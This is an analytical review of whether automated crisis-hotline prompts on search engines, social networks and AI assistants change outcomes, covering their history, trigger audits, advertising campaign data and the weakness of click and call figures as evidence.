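# Do Crisis-Hotline Prompts Change Outcomes? Evidence from Search Engines, Social Media and AI Assistants

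## Crisis prompts and the steps from display to a life saved

A crisis prompt is a message that automatically shows crisis resources to a person whose words or searches suggest a risk of suicide. Search engines, social networks and AI assistants all show them. Most prompts give the number of a crisis line, a phone, text or chat service where trained staff or volunteers talk with people in crisis. In the United States the number is usually 988, which has reached the national Suicide and Crisis Lifeline since July 2022. The trigger for a prompt is either a list of search terms or a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories.

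### Forms

The most familiar form is the banner, which stays visible above or beside content. On a search engine, it appears at the top of the page, above the ordinary results. Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) note in *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* that these results can include harmful pages.

An interstitial is a screen that the user has to dismiss or answer before reaching the content. Facebook has used one for people whose friends had reported a worrying post. If the company's reviewers agreed that the person seemed suicidal, a series of screens offering help appeared at the next login, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Facebook plans to prevent suicides*.

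Outside organisations can also buy a place on the results page by choosing search terms, writing an advertisement and paying the search engine for each click. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) reports on a campaign that ran in the United States for 16 days in 2019. Any of 28 search terms could trigger the advertisement, which led to a landing page with a link to the national hotline. Google showed the advertisement 16,505 times and people clicked on it 664 times, a click-through rate (clicks divided by displays) of 4.02 percent. The campaign produced 101 calls at an average cost of $13.57 each.

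A prewritten text message directs the person to a friend or relative. *More mental health resources for the moments you need them* (Bell, 2023) announced Google's version, which lists a few conversation starters below the 988 number for searchers to send by text. One of them ends with "can we chat?", according to FOX 5 DC's *Google to add pre-written text prompts to suicide-related search results*.

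AI assistants use two further forms of prompt, sometimes together. One is hotline text in the chatbot's own reply. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says ChatGPT is trained to refer people to 988 in the United States, the Samaritans crisis line in Britain and an online directory elsewhere. The other is a banner beside the chat, which does not depend on what the chatbot writes. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that a separate detection system triggers this banner. If a user dismisses it, it stays hidden for about two hours. Anthropic accepts false alarms in order to miss fewer people who could use the help.

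### A short history

The practice of showing crisis prompts began in 2009, when Google started to display the poison-control number above the results of relevant searches. A mother in the United States had told the company that she struggled to find the number after her daughter swallowed something. Google's *Helping you find emergency information when you need it* (2010) recounts that employees who had been affected by suicide then proposed the same for suicide prevention. The new result went live on 31 March 2010. eSchool News' *‘Suicide’ query prompts Google to offer hotline number* (2010) reported that it took precedence over the ordinary links and stood out more than an advertisement.

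Google chose to show the number only for searches that seemed to signal an immediate crisis, a spokesman told ABC News. Heussner (2010), in *Google 'Suicide' Search Feature Offers Lifeline*, found that one of two nearly identical questions brought up the number and the other did not. That November, Google extended its emergency results, in varying combinations, to 13 more countries. It also said the Lifeline had reported a 9 percent rise in legitimate calls since April. That figure compares calls before and after the launch without a comparison group, so it includes the effect of anything else that changed call volume in those months.

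Social networks first relied on reports by users. From December 2011, a Facebook user could report a friend's post, and after a review the friend received an email with the Lifeline's number and a link to a confidential chat. *Facebook aims to help prevent suicide* (Donald, 2011) reported that Facebook had built no software to scan for suicidal posts, and that its spokesman told the Associated Press that doing so would be far too difficult. Less than six years later, *Building a Safer Community With New Suicide Prevention Tools* (Callison-Burch, Guadagno and Davis, 2017) announced a limited US test of pattern recognition that picked out posts for human review even when nobody had reported them. By then Facebook also offered prewritten text for contacting a friend, six years before Google did.

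In June 2013 Apple's Siri began offering to connect users who mentioned suicide to the Lifeline, and listing nearby prevention centres if they declined, according to Engadget's *Apple updates Siri to help those considering suicide to get help* (2013). In *Smartphone-Based Conversational Agents and Responses to Questions About Mental Health, Interpersonal Violence* (2016), Miner, Milstein and colleagues put a plain statement of suicidal intent to four assistants on 68 phones. Siri and Google Now referred the user to a helpline. Samsung's S Voice recognised the statement as concerning but gave no number, and Microsoft's Cortana ran a web search.

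Google's search result switched to 988 when the new number opened in July 2022 (Merritt, 2022, *Suicide prevention resources on Google Search*). AI companies then adopted much the same approach. OpenAI says it has trained its models to give supportive replies since early 2023. Anthropic described its classifier and banner in December 2025. In April 2026, Google introduced a one-touch hotline card for Gemini that stays available for the rest of the conversation (Bell and Richardson, 2026, *An update on our mental health work*).

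Crisis prompts, once voluntary, are becoming a legal duty. The British communications regulator, Ofcom, expects search services, among other measures, to provide crisis prevention information in response to searches about suicide (*Protecting people from online suicide and self-harm material*, 2025). The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators of companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

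### The argument for prompts

*The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which fewer than half of people contemplating suicide sought professional help before an attempt. Many of them go online. *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* (Bojanić, Kenworthy and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with twelve mental health clinicians in England, who regarded a patient's online research into suicide as a warning sign. Some also saw it as a chance to intervene. A search engine or chatbot can show a prompt during that research, when no clinician is present. Google's spokesman said in 2010 that a person in a suicidal crisis might benefit from calling the hotline.

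For that to save lives, six things have to be true.

1. The prompt appears to people at risk. A trigger can miss them, and it can fire for students, novelists and worried parents.
2. Those people notice the prompt and act on it. Eye-tracking research suggests that web users tend to ignore anything shaped like a banner, a habit that goes by the name of banner blindness.
3. The contact is additional, meaning that it would not have happened without the prompt. Someone who searches for the hotline by name was probably about to call it anyway.
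4. The contact helps. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* covers nine studies of telephone crisis lines, and all of them found less suicidal distress after the call, though they measured it in quite different ways.
5. Fewer people die. Relief at the end of a call is one finding and survival a year later is another. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, identified only one randomised trial that had looked at longer-term effects.
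6. The prompt does no harm that offsets the gain, for instance by putting off a person who would otherwise have gone on talking.

The first five premises combine like factors in a multiplication, so strength in the others cannot make up for one that is close to zero. For example, even if a crisis line halved its callers' risk of death, a prompt for it would save nobody if the only people who saw it were not at risk, such as novelists doing research.

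Companies can easily count displays and clicks, but they can seldom tell whether a contact would have happened without the prompt, and they almost never learn who died. This makes it appealing to use a proxy outcome, which is easy to count and stands in for the outcome of interest. Clicks are a doubtful proxy even for calls because, as Cheng and Yom-Tov note, a person can read the number off the screen and dial it without clicking. The California law relies on a proxy even further from the goal. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referral notices they issued, a number that grows whenever a trigger becomes more sensitive, whether or not anyone calls.

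### A worked example with invented numbers

All the inputs in this example are invented. A few real figures show whether they are of a sensible size.

Suppose a search engine displays a banner 100,000 times and 600 calls follow, which is close to the rate for the advertisement in the 2019 campaign (0.61 percent of displays). If half of the callers would have called anyway, the banner produces 300 additional calls, and if the crisis line answers 90 percent of those, it produces 270 additional conversations. Ninety percent is a somewhat cautious assumption for a well-funded service, since callers to the US Veterans Crisis Line abandoned only 2.78 percent of calls in 2019, according to *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population*.

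Now suppose that, without the conversation, 0.5 percent of these callers would die by suicide within a year, and that the conversation lowers this risk by a tenth. Among 270 people the expected number of deaths without help is 270 × 0.005 = 1.35. A tenth of that is 0.135. The whole calculation is:

100,000 × 0.006 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.135 deaths averted

That comes to one death averted for about every 740,000 displays. A large search engine could show a banner that many times at little cost, so even an effect this small could be worthwhile.

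Doubling any one factor doubles the result, but some assumptions could plausibly be further off than others. The table varies each assumption separately over an invented range.

| Assumption | Starting value | Range | Deaths averted per 100,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per 100,000 displays | 600 | 300 to 1,200 | 0.07 to 0.27 |
| Share of calls that are additional | 50% | 10% to 90% | 0.03 to 0.24 |
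| Share of calls answered | 90% | 80% to 97% | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Callers' risk of death within a year, without the conversation | 0.5% | 0.012% to 2% | 0.003 to 0.54 |
| Reduction in that risk | 10% | 0% to 30% | 0 to 0.41 |

The callers' own risk affects the result most, changing it by a factor of more than 160. The low estimate of that risk is roughly the suicide rate of the US population, about 12 deaths per 100,000 people a year, and would apply if the banner drew calls mainly from people in no particular danger. Real callers can be at far higher risk. *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers* followed young people whom a Chinese hotline had rated as high-risk, and 278 of the 1,656 it reached, or 16.8 percent, had a suicidal act within twelve months. That figure counts suicidal acts, so it cannot go into the table as a death rate, but it shows how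 much the result depends on who calls. The trigger largely determines who calls, and a broader trigger brings in more calls but may well lower the callers' average risk.

Only the reduction in risk has a range that includes zero, and if it is zero, the total is zero whatever the other assumptions are. Whether the crisis line answers promptly is probably the easiest of the five assumptions to measure, but it hardly changes the total.

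This calculation includes only benefits that come from a call, so it leaves out a person who texts a sister because of the prompt. It also leaves out harm. The benefit reaches 270 people, but the banner could harm anyone who sees it. One additional death per 740,000 displays would cancel the gain, and no study of ordinary size could detect a harm that rare.

### Three research methods

Few studies of prompts count deaths because these numbers are so small. In the example, with a million displays in each of two groups, the expected difference is between one and two deaths, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers therefore mostly study earlier steps in the chain, and three methods are common.

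In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the intervention, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. Onie and colleagues ran a second campaign in Australia as a randomised trial, but they randomised people who had already clicked on the advertisement, sending them to either a general landing page or one for their age group. The trial therefore cannot show how many people sought help because of the advertisement.

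An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they dropped out or ignored what they were shown. If 300 of 50,000 people shown a banner went on to call, the analysis compares all 50,000 with the group that wasn't shown one. Comparing only the 300 callers with that group would be misleading, because they were probably more willing to seek help from the start.

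A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change over time in a group that got an intervention with the change in a group that did not. If calls had risen by 6 percent in a similar country without Google's 2010 result, while the Lifeline's rose by 9 percent, the estimated effect would be 3 percentage points. The estimate depends on the assumption that calls in both countries would otherwise have followed the same trend.

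## Whether prompts appear to the people at risk

People at risk won't see a crisis prompt if their searches about suicide don't trigger one, or if they never make such a search. Researchers have run more than three million simulated searches to measure how often Google shows a prompt. People at risk who never search about suicide are much harder to count, and they may well outnumber those whose searches don't trigger a prompt.

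### How a trigger decides

A keyword system shows the prompt when a search contains a word or phrase on a stored list. This is cheap to run and predictable, but it can miss misspellings, slang and other languages. A classifier is trained on examples that people have labelled, then scores how likely each new text is to signal danger. The company chooses the score above which the prompt appears. A lower threshold detects more people at risk but produces more false alarms.

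Google does not disclose what triggers its hotline prompts. Borge, Cosgrove and colleagues tested Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo in March 2021 for *How Search Engines Handle Suicide Queries* and concluded that search engines probably relied on simple keyword matching.

### False alarms and the base rate

Sensitivity is the share of people at risk who get the prompt. Specificity is the share of people not at risk who don't get it. Positive predictive value is the share of prompts that go to people at risk. It depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all users who are at risk.

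Suppose that one in every 1,000 users of an AI assistant is at risk, and that the assistant's classifier has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent. All three figures are assumptions. Among a million users, 1,000 are at risk and 900 of them get the prompt. One percent of the other 999,000 get it too, which makes 9,990 false alarms. The positive predictive value is:

900 / (900 + 9,990) = 8.3 percent

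About eleven of every twelve prompts go to someone who is not at risk, even though the classifier classifies about 99 percent of users correctly. The table repeats the calculation for the same classifier at higher base rates.

| Share of users at risk | At risk and get the prompt | Not at risk and get the prompt | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
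| 10% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

A search engine that shows prompts only for searches about suicide probably falls nearer the bottom of this table, because people who make those searches are at higher risk than users in general. Nearer the top is a classifier that screens every conversation on a chatbot.

Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), in *Equal access to online information?*, argue that one missed chance to save a life outweighs many false alarms. They acknowledge that companies may worry about users' discomfort and privacy, but maintain that an unneeded prompt does no harm to anyone's health, a claim their study did not test.

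### Audits of Google's prompt

Communication researchers Scherr, Haim and Arendt audited Google by renting servers in several countries and running programs called virtual agents on them. Each agent opened a browser with no history, searched Google for a term and recorded whether the prompt appeared. The agent drew its terms at random from one of three lists: potentially harmful searches, such as requests for ways to die; help-seeking searches, such as how to overcome suicidal thoughts; and ordinary words, which served as a control.

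In an earlier German audit with 1,200 agents, the prompt appeared after 25 percent of harmful searches and 11 percent of help-seeking ones. In July 2017 the team extended the test to 11 countries. The prompt appeared after 92 percent of harmful searches in Australia, Ireland, Britain and the United States, but after only 36 percent in Japan, 22 percent in Germany and 11 percent in India. It never appeared in Canada.

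Language explained much of the gap. In India, harmful searches brought up the prompt 91 percent of the time in English, 10 percent in Hindi and never in Telugu. In Singapore, the rate was 92 percent in English and zero in Mandarin, the most common language in homes there.

In *Algorithms without frontiers?*, Scherr, Arendt and Haim repeated the exercise in March and April 2021 with 1.6 million searches in 17 countries and 16 languages. The rate at which Google showed the prompt for harmful searches had risen by 68 percentage points in Germany and 72 in South Korea, and Canada now had the prompt in both English and French. The prompt never appeared in Sweden, South Africa or Bahrain, although the researchers list Sweden among the 14 countries where Google originally offered it. The table gives their results for countries where people search in more than one language.

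| Country | Language of the search | Prompt after harmful searches | Prompt after help-seeking searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 100% | 68% |
| United States | Spanish | 94% | 25% |
| Canada | English | 100% | 69% |
| Canada | French | 99% | 62% |
| India | English | 100% | 68% |
| India | Hindi | 13% | 0% |
| India | Telugu | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore | English | 100% | 69% |
| Singapore | Mandarin or Malay | 0% | 0% |

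So an American who asked Google for help in Spanish was much less likely to see the prompt than one who asked in English. The researchers could not tell whether Google had left terms out of its lists for other languages or translated them badly, and the company did not answer their questions.

In every language where the prompt appeared, it appeared less often for people looking for help than for people looking for a way to die. That fits Google's original decision to reserve it for an immediate crisis. But someone who asks how to overcome suicidal thoughts is presumably more willing than most to call a crisis line, so the prompt misses some of the people most likely to call.

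### How far to trust the display rates

The rates for help-seeking searches are less reliable than one would expect from the number of simulated searches. In mid-March 2021, English-language searches from Canada brought up the prompt 69 percent of the time, but about two weeks later they did so only 37 percent of the time. Britain, Ireland, Australia and Singapore showed a similar drop between the first and last rounds of the audit, while the United States stayed at 68 percent. Google may have changed something between rounds, or the test may have changed. Compared with 64 percent in 2017, Britain's rate improved slightly if measured by the first round and fell steeply if measured by the last.

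The results also depend on which search terms are tested. The lists for the first 2017 test held only 10 to 20 terms each, and repeating a term a thousand times doesn't show what happens with terms that are not on the list. In the United States, the rate for help-seeking searches rose from 34 percent in January 2017 to 61 percent in July, after local experts had added terms.

Borge and colleagues got a very different result for Spanish in the same month as the 2021 audit. They ran ten queries in each language on each of the three search engines, switching the engines' settings to Spanish for the Spanish queries. Hotline information appeared for 53 percent of the English queries and 13 percent (4 of 30) of the Spanish ones. Even if all four were on Google, its rate in Spanish would be 40 percent, compared with 94 percent for harmful searches in the larger audit. The sample is tiny, but it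 may be closer to what people in danger type, because most of the queries mentioned a specific method and some came from research on people who were later hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

Prompts generally seem to appear less reliably when a search is specific. In Borge and colleagues' test, queries about a particular method brought up a hotline less often than general ones. *Investigating Google's suicide-prevention efforts in celebrity suicides using agent-based testing* (Arendt, Haim and Scherr, 2020) examined searches in four European countries. As Scherr and colleagues describe the result, adding a celebrity's name to a search about suicide stopped the prompt from appearing at all.

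People who make specific queries may also have the greatest need for something other than the ordinary results. On Bing, 31 percent of the results for method-specific queries encouraged suicide or discussed ways to die. Borge and colleagues think removing or demoting such pages would probably do more good than adding a hotline number.

Google showed hotline information for 55 percent of queries, Bing for 35 percent and DuckDuckGo for 10 percent. A DuckDuckGo spokesperson told LBC that it takes most of its web links from Bing. A smaller search engine that licenses another company's results evidently does not get the hotline prompts with them.

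The audits provide little evidence about false alarms. None of the control words triggered the prompt, but they were all everyday nouns, verbs and adjectives. A fairer test would use searches about suicide made for study or work, such as those of a nursing student or a crime novelist.

All these figures date from 2021 or earlier, before Google switched its US prompt to 988 and before AI-written summaries became common above the links. They are evidence of how such triggers fail, but they do not reliably indicate how often Google's trigger fails today.

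### People who never trigger a prompt

Borge and colleagues tried ten queries on three search engines in two languages. One query, which expressed hopelessness without mentioning suicide or a method, never brought up a hotline.

Many people at risk may search only for the problems they face, without mentioning suicide. Someone whose thoughts of suicide began with a debt may look up bankruptcy, and someone who has just gone through a divorce may look up loneliness. A search engine could show the prompt on all such searches, but very few people who search about debt are likely to be at risk, so the prompt's positive predictive value would be very low for those searches. Some words would help identify the people at risk, but searches are often only a few words long. A chatbot conversation can provide more information, since a user who starts with a question about debt may go on to say how bad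 things are.

Other people do not research suicide online at all. VICE reports that the researcher Lucy Biddle interviewed 22 people who had attempted suicide, and that five of them had deliberately used the internet for research. Even a search trigger that never failed would have had little chance of reaching the other 17. The attempts date from 2004 to 2009, so the share of people who research suicide online is probably higher now. Clinicians are not well placed to supply a newer figure, since all twelve interviewed by Bojanić and colleagues said they did not routinely ask patients about such research.

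The prompt misses people at risk who never make an explicit search, and some of those who do. If 40 percent of people at risk ever made an explicit search (a hypothetical figure) and the prompt appeared for 90 percent of them, it would reach 36 percent of people at risk. Showing the prompt to everyone who made an explicit search would raise that to only 40 percent.

### Social networks

Ofcom notes that social network users may come across material about suicide without searching for it, either by accident or because an algorithm recommends it. A prompt triggered only by searches will not reach these users, so a network also has to examine what people post and view. This raises the base-rate problem again, because most posts have nothing to do with suicide.

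Outsiders can test a search engine by typing into it. To test how a social network responds to a worrying post, they would have to publish one, possibly in front of real users. The prompt might also depend on the account's history. Public pages are easier to check. Borge and colleagues found support information on 73 percent of the pages from the question-and-answer site Quora in their search results, compared with 17 percent of all the pages they collected. Only one of the four Quora pages in Spanish had it.

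Ofcom's codes recommend that social networks direct children to support when they search for suicide or self-harm material, and also when they post, share or report it.

### What Ofcom expects of search engines

The British rules apply to general search services with more than 7 million monthly users in the country. Ofcom's *Draft consolidated version of search code*, from June 2026, asks these services to detect general queries about suicide or self-harm and queries seeking practical information about methods, and to respond with crisis information. The information must be prominent and suitable for as many users as possible, including children. It must include links to free support and a 24-hour helpline open to people of any age anywhere in the United Kingdom.

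The duties behind this measure have applied to suicide since March 2025. In June 2026, Ofcom decided to extend the measure to self-harm, but that change still had to go through a parliamentary process when Ofcom's *Illegal Harms updates* (2026) appeared. A separate code for children has covered searches about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders since July 2025. Companies may choose other effective measures, but Ofcom treats companies that follow the recommended ones as having complied.

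Much of Ofcom's evidence concerns the danger of harmful content. Its 2026 statement cites research linking exposure to self-harm material with worse mood and, in the most serious cases, a higher likelihood of self-harm or suicidal behaviour. Ofcom also commissioned a study of harmful search results from the Network Contagion Research Institute, which *Ofcom fires warning shot to search engines on self-harm content* describes as an input to the children's codes. The regulator highlighted cryptic search terms, for which there may be few safe pages. These risks are a good reason to act on such searches, but they are not evidence that a helpline number changes what people do next.

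Google replied to the study that crisis panels appear at the top of the page when people search for information about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. In the 2021 audit, this was nearly true in Britain for harmful searches about suicide, but much less so for help-seeking ones.

Ofcom used to publish examples of the coded terms people use to get around moderation, but it removed them in 2026. It reasoned that the list could lead vulnerable readers to harmful material, and that users would change their vocabulary once companies caught on. The National Confidential Inquiry into Suicide and Safety in Mental Health, a British research programme, replied that companies could build better protections if they had a safe way to see known dangerous queries. Ofcom agreed that this could help but did not consider its public documents the right place. Companies therefore have to keep updating their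 keyword lists, finding new terms themselves or through a private channel.

Ofcom sets no standard for how well searches must trigger crisis information. Under the same draft code, companies that use software to detect intimate images shared without consent should balance precision (the share of flagged images that are flagged correctly) against recall (the share of such images that the software detects), and review that balance at least every six months. The measure on crisis information requires neither, and it sets no minimum display rate. It also does not mention searches in languages other than English or cover searches that express despair without mentioning suicide or self-harm.

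## What clicks and calls can and cannot show

Clicks on a prompt are the easiest response to count, followed by calls. The most detailed public figures come from the two Google advertising campaigns that Onie and colleagues ran. Their advertisements appeared below any banner that Google itself showed, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people respond to the banner.

### Two advertising campaigns

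In the American campaign of 2019, 15 percent of clicks led to a call (101 of 664). Google's advertising software, not the hotline, counted the calls, so the figure doesn't show how many callers reached a counsellor. The researchers also didn't know whether the people who clicked were suicidal. The campaign does show that an outside organisation can put an advertisement in front of people making such searches, and that some of them will use it to call.

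The share of people who call after clicking seems to vary a good deal. Patrick Berlinquette, one of the paper's authors, had earlier run his own campaign, in which 28 percent of those who clicked dialled the hotline, according to his 2019 New York Times essay *I Used Google Ads for Social Engineering. It Worked*, reposted by the Information Professionals Association.

The second campaign ran in Australia in March 2022 until its budget ran out. Google showed the advertisements 120,881 times, and people clicked 6,227 times (5.15 percent). This time the landing page went beyond a hotline link and offered stories from people who had been through a suicidal crisis, calming activities and descriptions of support services.

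About 90 percent of the 120,881 displays followed searches about distress or problems such as debt, with no mention of suicide. Onie and colleagues nevertheless describe all the displays as reaching people who searched for suicide-related terms. The table gives their results for each type of search. Advertisers call it a "conversion" when a visitor does something the advertiser wanted.

| Type of search | Displays | Clicks per display | Conversions per click | Conversions per display |
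|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress, without mention of suicide | 108,219 | 5.11% | 21.9% | 1.12% |
| Explicitly suicidal | 3,369 | 3.50% | 31.4% | 1.10% |
| Seeking help for suicidal thoughts | 9,079 | 6.33% | 29.7% | 1.88% |
| A specific method | 223 | 1.79% | 0% (0 of 4) | 0% |

Excluding the tiny group who searched for a method, people were least likely to click after an explicitly suicidal search and most likely to click after a search for help. But people who clicked after an explicit search were more likely to take an action on the page, which counted as a conversion, than people who clicked after a search about distress. These differences cancelled out, and about 1.1 percent of displays led to a conversion for both explicit and distress searches. A charity that judged its campaign by click-through rate alone would shift its budget from explicit searches to searches about debt and loneliness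 without gaining conversions.

The click rate after explicit searches may have been low for several reasons. The team had designed the advertisements for people who were not yet in crisis, and none of the advertisements contained the word "suicide". Google's banner may also have first reached some of the people who made explicit searches. If so, the rate would be low partly because the banner had already directed them to help.

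### What counted as a conversion

In the American campaign the only conversion was a call. In the Australian one, any of four actions counted: clicking a button to see support services, downloading a file, clicking a link to call a service, or spending more than two minutes on the site.

The last of these is weak evidence of help. Someone who spends two minutes reading how another person survived a crisis may well benefit, which was partly the page's purpose. But a psychology student would also count, as would anyone who left the page open without reading it. The published results combine the four actions, so the 1,419 conversions could include many attempts to call a service or very few.

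For the same reason, the Australian campaign's cost of about $13 per conversion is not comparable to the American campaign's $13.57 per call. Onie and colleagues report that the Australian campaign's conversion rate per display was 1.91 times the American one, but the Australian team counted more kinds of action as conversions.

### What the trial randomised

Onie and colleagues randomised only which landing page Australians saw after clicking an advertisement, not who saw the advertisement, though they present the study as a randomised controlled trial. Half of those who clicked were meant to get the general page and half a page for their age group (18 to 24, 25 to 44, or 45 and over).

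The trial therefore tested tailoring, and the result went against the researchers' expectations. After searches about distress, 23.9 percent of clicks on the general version led to a conversion, compared with 20.3 percent of clicks on the tailored versions. For the other searches, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

The paper describes an equal split between the two groups in this comparison, but its table shows about 2,840 clicks in the general group and 3,390 in the tailored one. An even random split of that many clicks would almost never be so unequal, which suggests that something besides chance affected who ended up in which group.

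The study did not evaluate any effect on health, so the university's ethics committee did not regard it as a clinical trial. Its data do not support conclusions about health effects.

### The advertising average

Onie and colleagues had no control group, so they compared their results with the average for Google advertisements, where 3.17 percent of displays led to a click and 3.75 percent of clicks led to a conversion. The American campaign produced about five times as many conversions per display as that average, and the Australian campaign nearly ten times as many.

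The average is a poor comparison because it covers a different activity. Search Engine Journal lists cars, finance, home improvement, shopping and travel among the industries in a recent edition of the marketing firm WordStream's benchmarks. A conversion in those industries may be a purchase or a request for a quote. A call to a crisis line is free, and the American landing page offered nothing else to do. The hotline's higher conversion rate therefore does not show that its advertisement caused the calls.

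The average also changes over time. Search Engine Land reported that WordStream's average conversion rate had risen to 8.18 percent by 2025. *CTR Benchmarks for Paid Advertising*, a page by the marketing vendor Digital Thrive, gives two average click rates, 6.66 percent and 3.17 percent. If the higher figure is used, both suicide prevention campaigns had below-average click rates, and the American campaign's overall advantage shrinks from five times the average to about 1.1 times. It would be unfair to judge a 2019 campaign by a 2025 benchmark, but an advantage that depends so heavily on the choice of benchmark means little.

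Onie and colleagues found the American difference highly statistically significant. Their test used industry totals of 985,804,416 displays, 31,250,000 clicks and 1,171,875 conversions. Those totals reproduce the two published percentages exactly, so someone probably calculated them from the percentages. In any case, a significance test can only rule out chance as the explanation for a difference, so this one could still come from comparing two unlike groups.

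### Whether Google's banner was also there

Google does not tell advertisers when its own crisis banner appears, so the researchers could not tell which searches showed the banner alongside the advertisement and which showed the advertisement alone. They argue that the campaign was useful either way, because people who called through the advertisement had either skipped the banner or, if no banner appeared, would not otherwise have sought help.

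Neither half of this argument shows that the advertisement led to calls that would not have happened otherwise. Without it, callers might have used the banner where there was one, found the number in the ordinary results, or already known it. The paper's conclusion that advertisements are needed even where a banner exists could still be right. The American advertisement, for example, mentioned that the hotline was anonymous and always open, which the banner may not have done. But only a comparison of similar searches with and without the advertisement could show whether it is.

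### The claim that banners raised calls by 10 percent

Onie and colleagues also write that banners have, in some cases, increased calls to the hotline by 10 percent. Their source is Heussner's ABC News article of 7 April 2010, published a week after Google's prompt went live. In the article, John Draper, the Lifeline's director, said traffic had risen by 10 percent, "an extra 700 people that we could attribute at least in part" to Google.

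Draper's two numbers imply a baseline of about 7,000 calls. The Lifeline answered 57,000 calls in July 2009, or roughly 1,800 a day, according to ABC News' *Spike in Suicide Calls Challenges Hotlines* (2009). At that rate, 7,000 calls is about four days' worth, so the 10 percent figure seems to rest on less than a week of data. That week included the Easter weekend, and the article does not say which earlier period Draper used for comparison.

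Google's later figure of 9 percent, from November 2010, covers a longer period, but calls had already been growing quickly before the prompt existed. There were 46 percent more calls in July 2009 than in January 2008, and about a quarter of the July calls concerned economic distress during the recession. At that pace, calls would rise by 9 percent in about four months without the prompt.

Growth slowed later but did not stop. Draper (2015), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, put answered calls at about 1.5 million in 2014, which works out to average growth of about 1.3 percent a month since July 2009. At that rate, calls would have grown 9 or 10 percent in the seven months between the prompt's launch and Google's announcement, so the ordinary trend could account for the entire increase.

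Other events also affect call volume. 988 Lifeline's *By the Numbers* attributes increases in some years to news coverage of celebrity deaths and to a hit song named after the hotline's number.

The wording became more confident as the claim spread. Draper had credited Google "at least in part". Google's American announcement said only that the Lifeline had reported an increase since the launch. In the same month, Google's *Help for those searching for information about suicide* (2010) told British readers that implementing the feature "saw a 9% increase in calls". Thirteen years later, the introduction to a scientific paper stated that the banners "have increased" calls.

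The prompt may well have produced more calls, since Google was already handling an enormous number of searches. But the early figures are consistent with an effect of 10 percent, 2 percent or zero, so they can't be used as an estimate.

### What the platforms disclose

Large platforms could produce far better figures than these, but they appear to have published almost none. There seem to be no public counts of taps or calls from the crisis prompts on Instagram, Facebook, TikTok, Pinterest or YouTube.

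Singapore's online safety code requires social media services to offer local hotlines or similar help to users who search for high-risk terms, and to report on their measures every year. In its annual report, TikTok (2025) says that such searches lead to a page of local resources instead of videos, and includes a screenshot. TikTok does not say how many people saw the page or contacted a hotline from it. The report does give the number of Singaporean accounts TikTok removed in a year (69,101) and the average time readers spent on a sponsored newspaper article about parental controls (3 minutes and 32 seconds).

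Meta's *2024-2025 Annual Online Safety Report for Instagram* (2025) describes a similar redirection to local support organisations. The Singapore statistics announced in its summary are counts of content that Meta acted on. The regulator, IMDA, likewise assesses whether platforms offer such resources, not whether people use them.

Court cases have not filled the gap so far. At a federal trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, several US states presented internal Meta documents. According to the states, these showed that only a small share of teenagers on Instagram had adopted its safety tools (MLex, 2026). Teenagers have to adopt these tools, whereas crisis prompts appear automatically, so we can learn little about crisis prompts from this finding. But it does suggest that Meta tracks the use of its safety features and could do the same for its helpline screens.

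Meta has added another response to the same searches. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that Instagram would alert parents enrolled in its supervision programme if their children repeatedly searched for terms associated with suicide or self-harm.

Privacy is a good reason not to record who uses a crisis resource. Pinterest's *Introducing a more compassionate search experience for people in distress* says that the company does not track who uses its emotional well-being exercises and that an outside service stores the activity anonymously. Anonymous records are still enough to publish total use without revealing anything about individuals.

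Organisations tend to publish predictions or counts of displays. When TikTok expanded its resources in 2021, a director at its partner Crisis Text Line predicted "a profound impact" (quoted in TikTok, 2021). Ripple Suicide Prevention, which makes a browser tool that interrupts harmful searches, advertises that it has intercepted more than 120,000 searches. That number helps in judging the tool's reach, but it would be the same if every user had closed the message unread.

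### What clicks miss and what they overcount

Click counts can miss many of the calls a prompt produces. When Google launched its first prompt, people had to dial the number by hand. *Google Adds Click-to-Call for Emergency Numbers* (Zeman, 2011) reports that Google made emergency numbers tappable on mobile phones in March 2011, almost a year after the prompt launched. Until then, every call the prompt produced happened without a click on the number. Click-through rates still leave out the many people who search on one device and call from another, as well as those who remember the number and call a week later or give it to a friend.

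People who are in no danger also click on the prompts. In 2010 the Lifeline's online communications manager called the prompt a helpful resource for people searching for news about suicides, many of whom were presumably just following the news. Not every caller is suicidal either. The 988 Lifeline has published a thank-you message from a parent who called about a daughter's friend, and it says 34 percent of its calls concern mental health problems other than suicide. Such calls may do a lot of good, but a calculation of deaths averted should not count every caller as suicidal.

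Charities sometimes count actions unrelated to crisis support as conversions. According to Google's description of the Samaritans' search advertising, the charity tracks conversions to measure its campaigns, and its goals include fundraising, event sign-ups and volunteer recruitment as well as awareness of the helpline. An overall conversion rate across these goals could rise because more people signed up for a charity run.

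Call counts may overstate the effect most by including people who would have called anyway. In the American campaign, the 101 calls cost about $1,370 in total. If half of the callers would have found the hotline without the advertisement, each additional call cost about $27. If nine in ten would have, each additional call cost about $136.

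## Whether showing a prompt changes what people do next

Measuring a prompt's effect requires comparing what people do with and without it. The most reliable comparison would be a trial in which a search engine showed its suicide banner to a random half of the people whose searches triggered it. No search engine appears to have published such a trial.

As a partial substitute, Cheng and Yom-Tov compared people in Hong Kong and Taiwan who saw a suicide banner on Google with people there who saw none on Bing. In 2017 Bing showed a banner only in the United States and Britain, while Google also showed one in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The other field studies of this kind concern searches for child sexual abuse material and for content that promotes anorexia.

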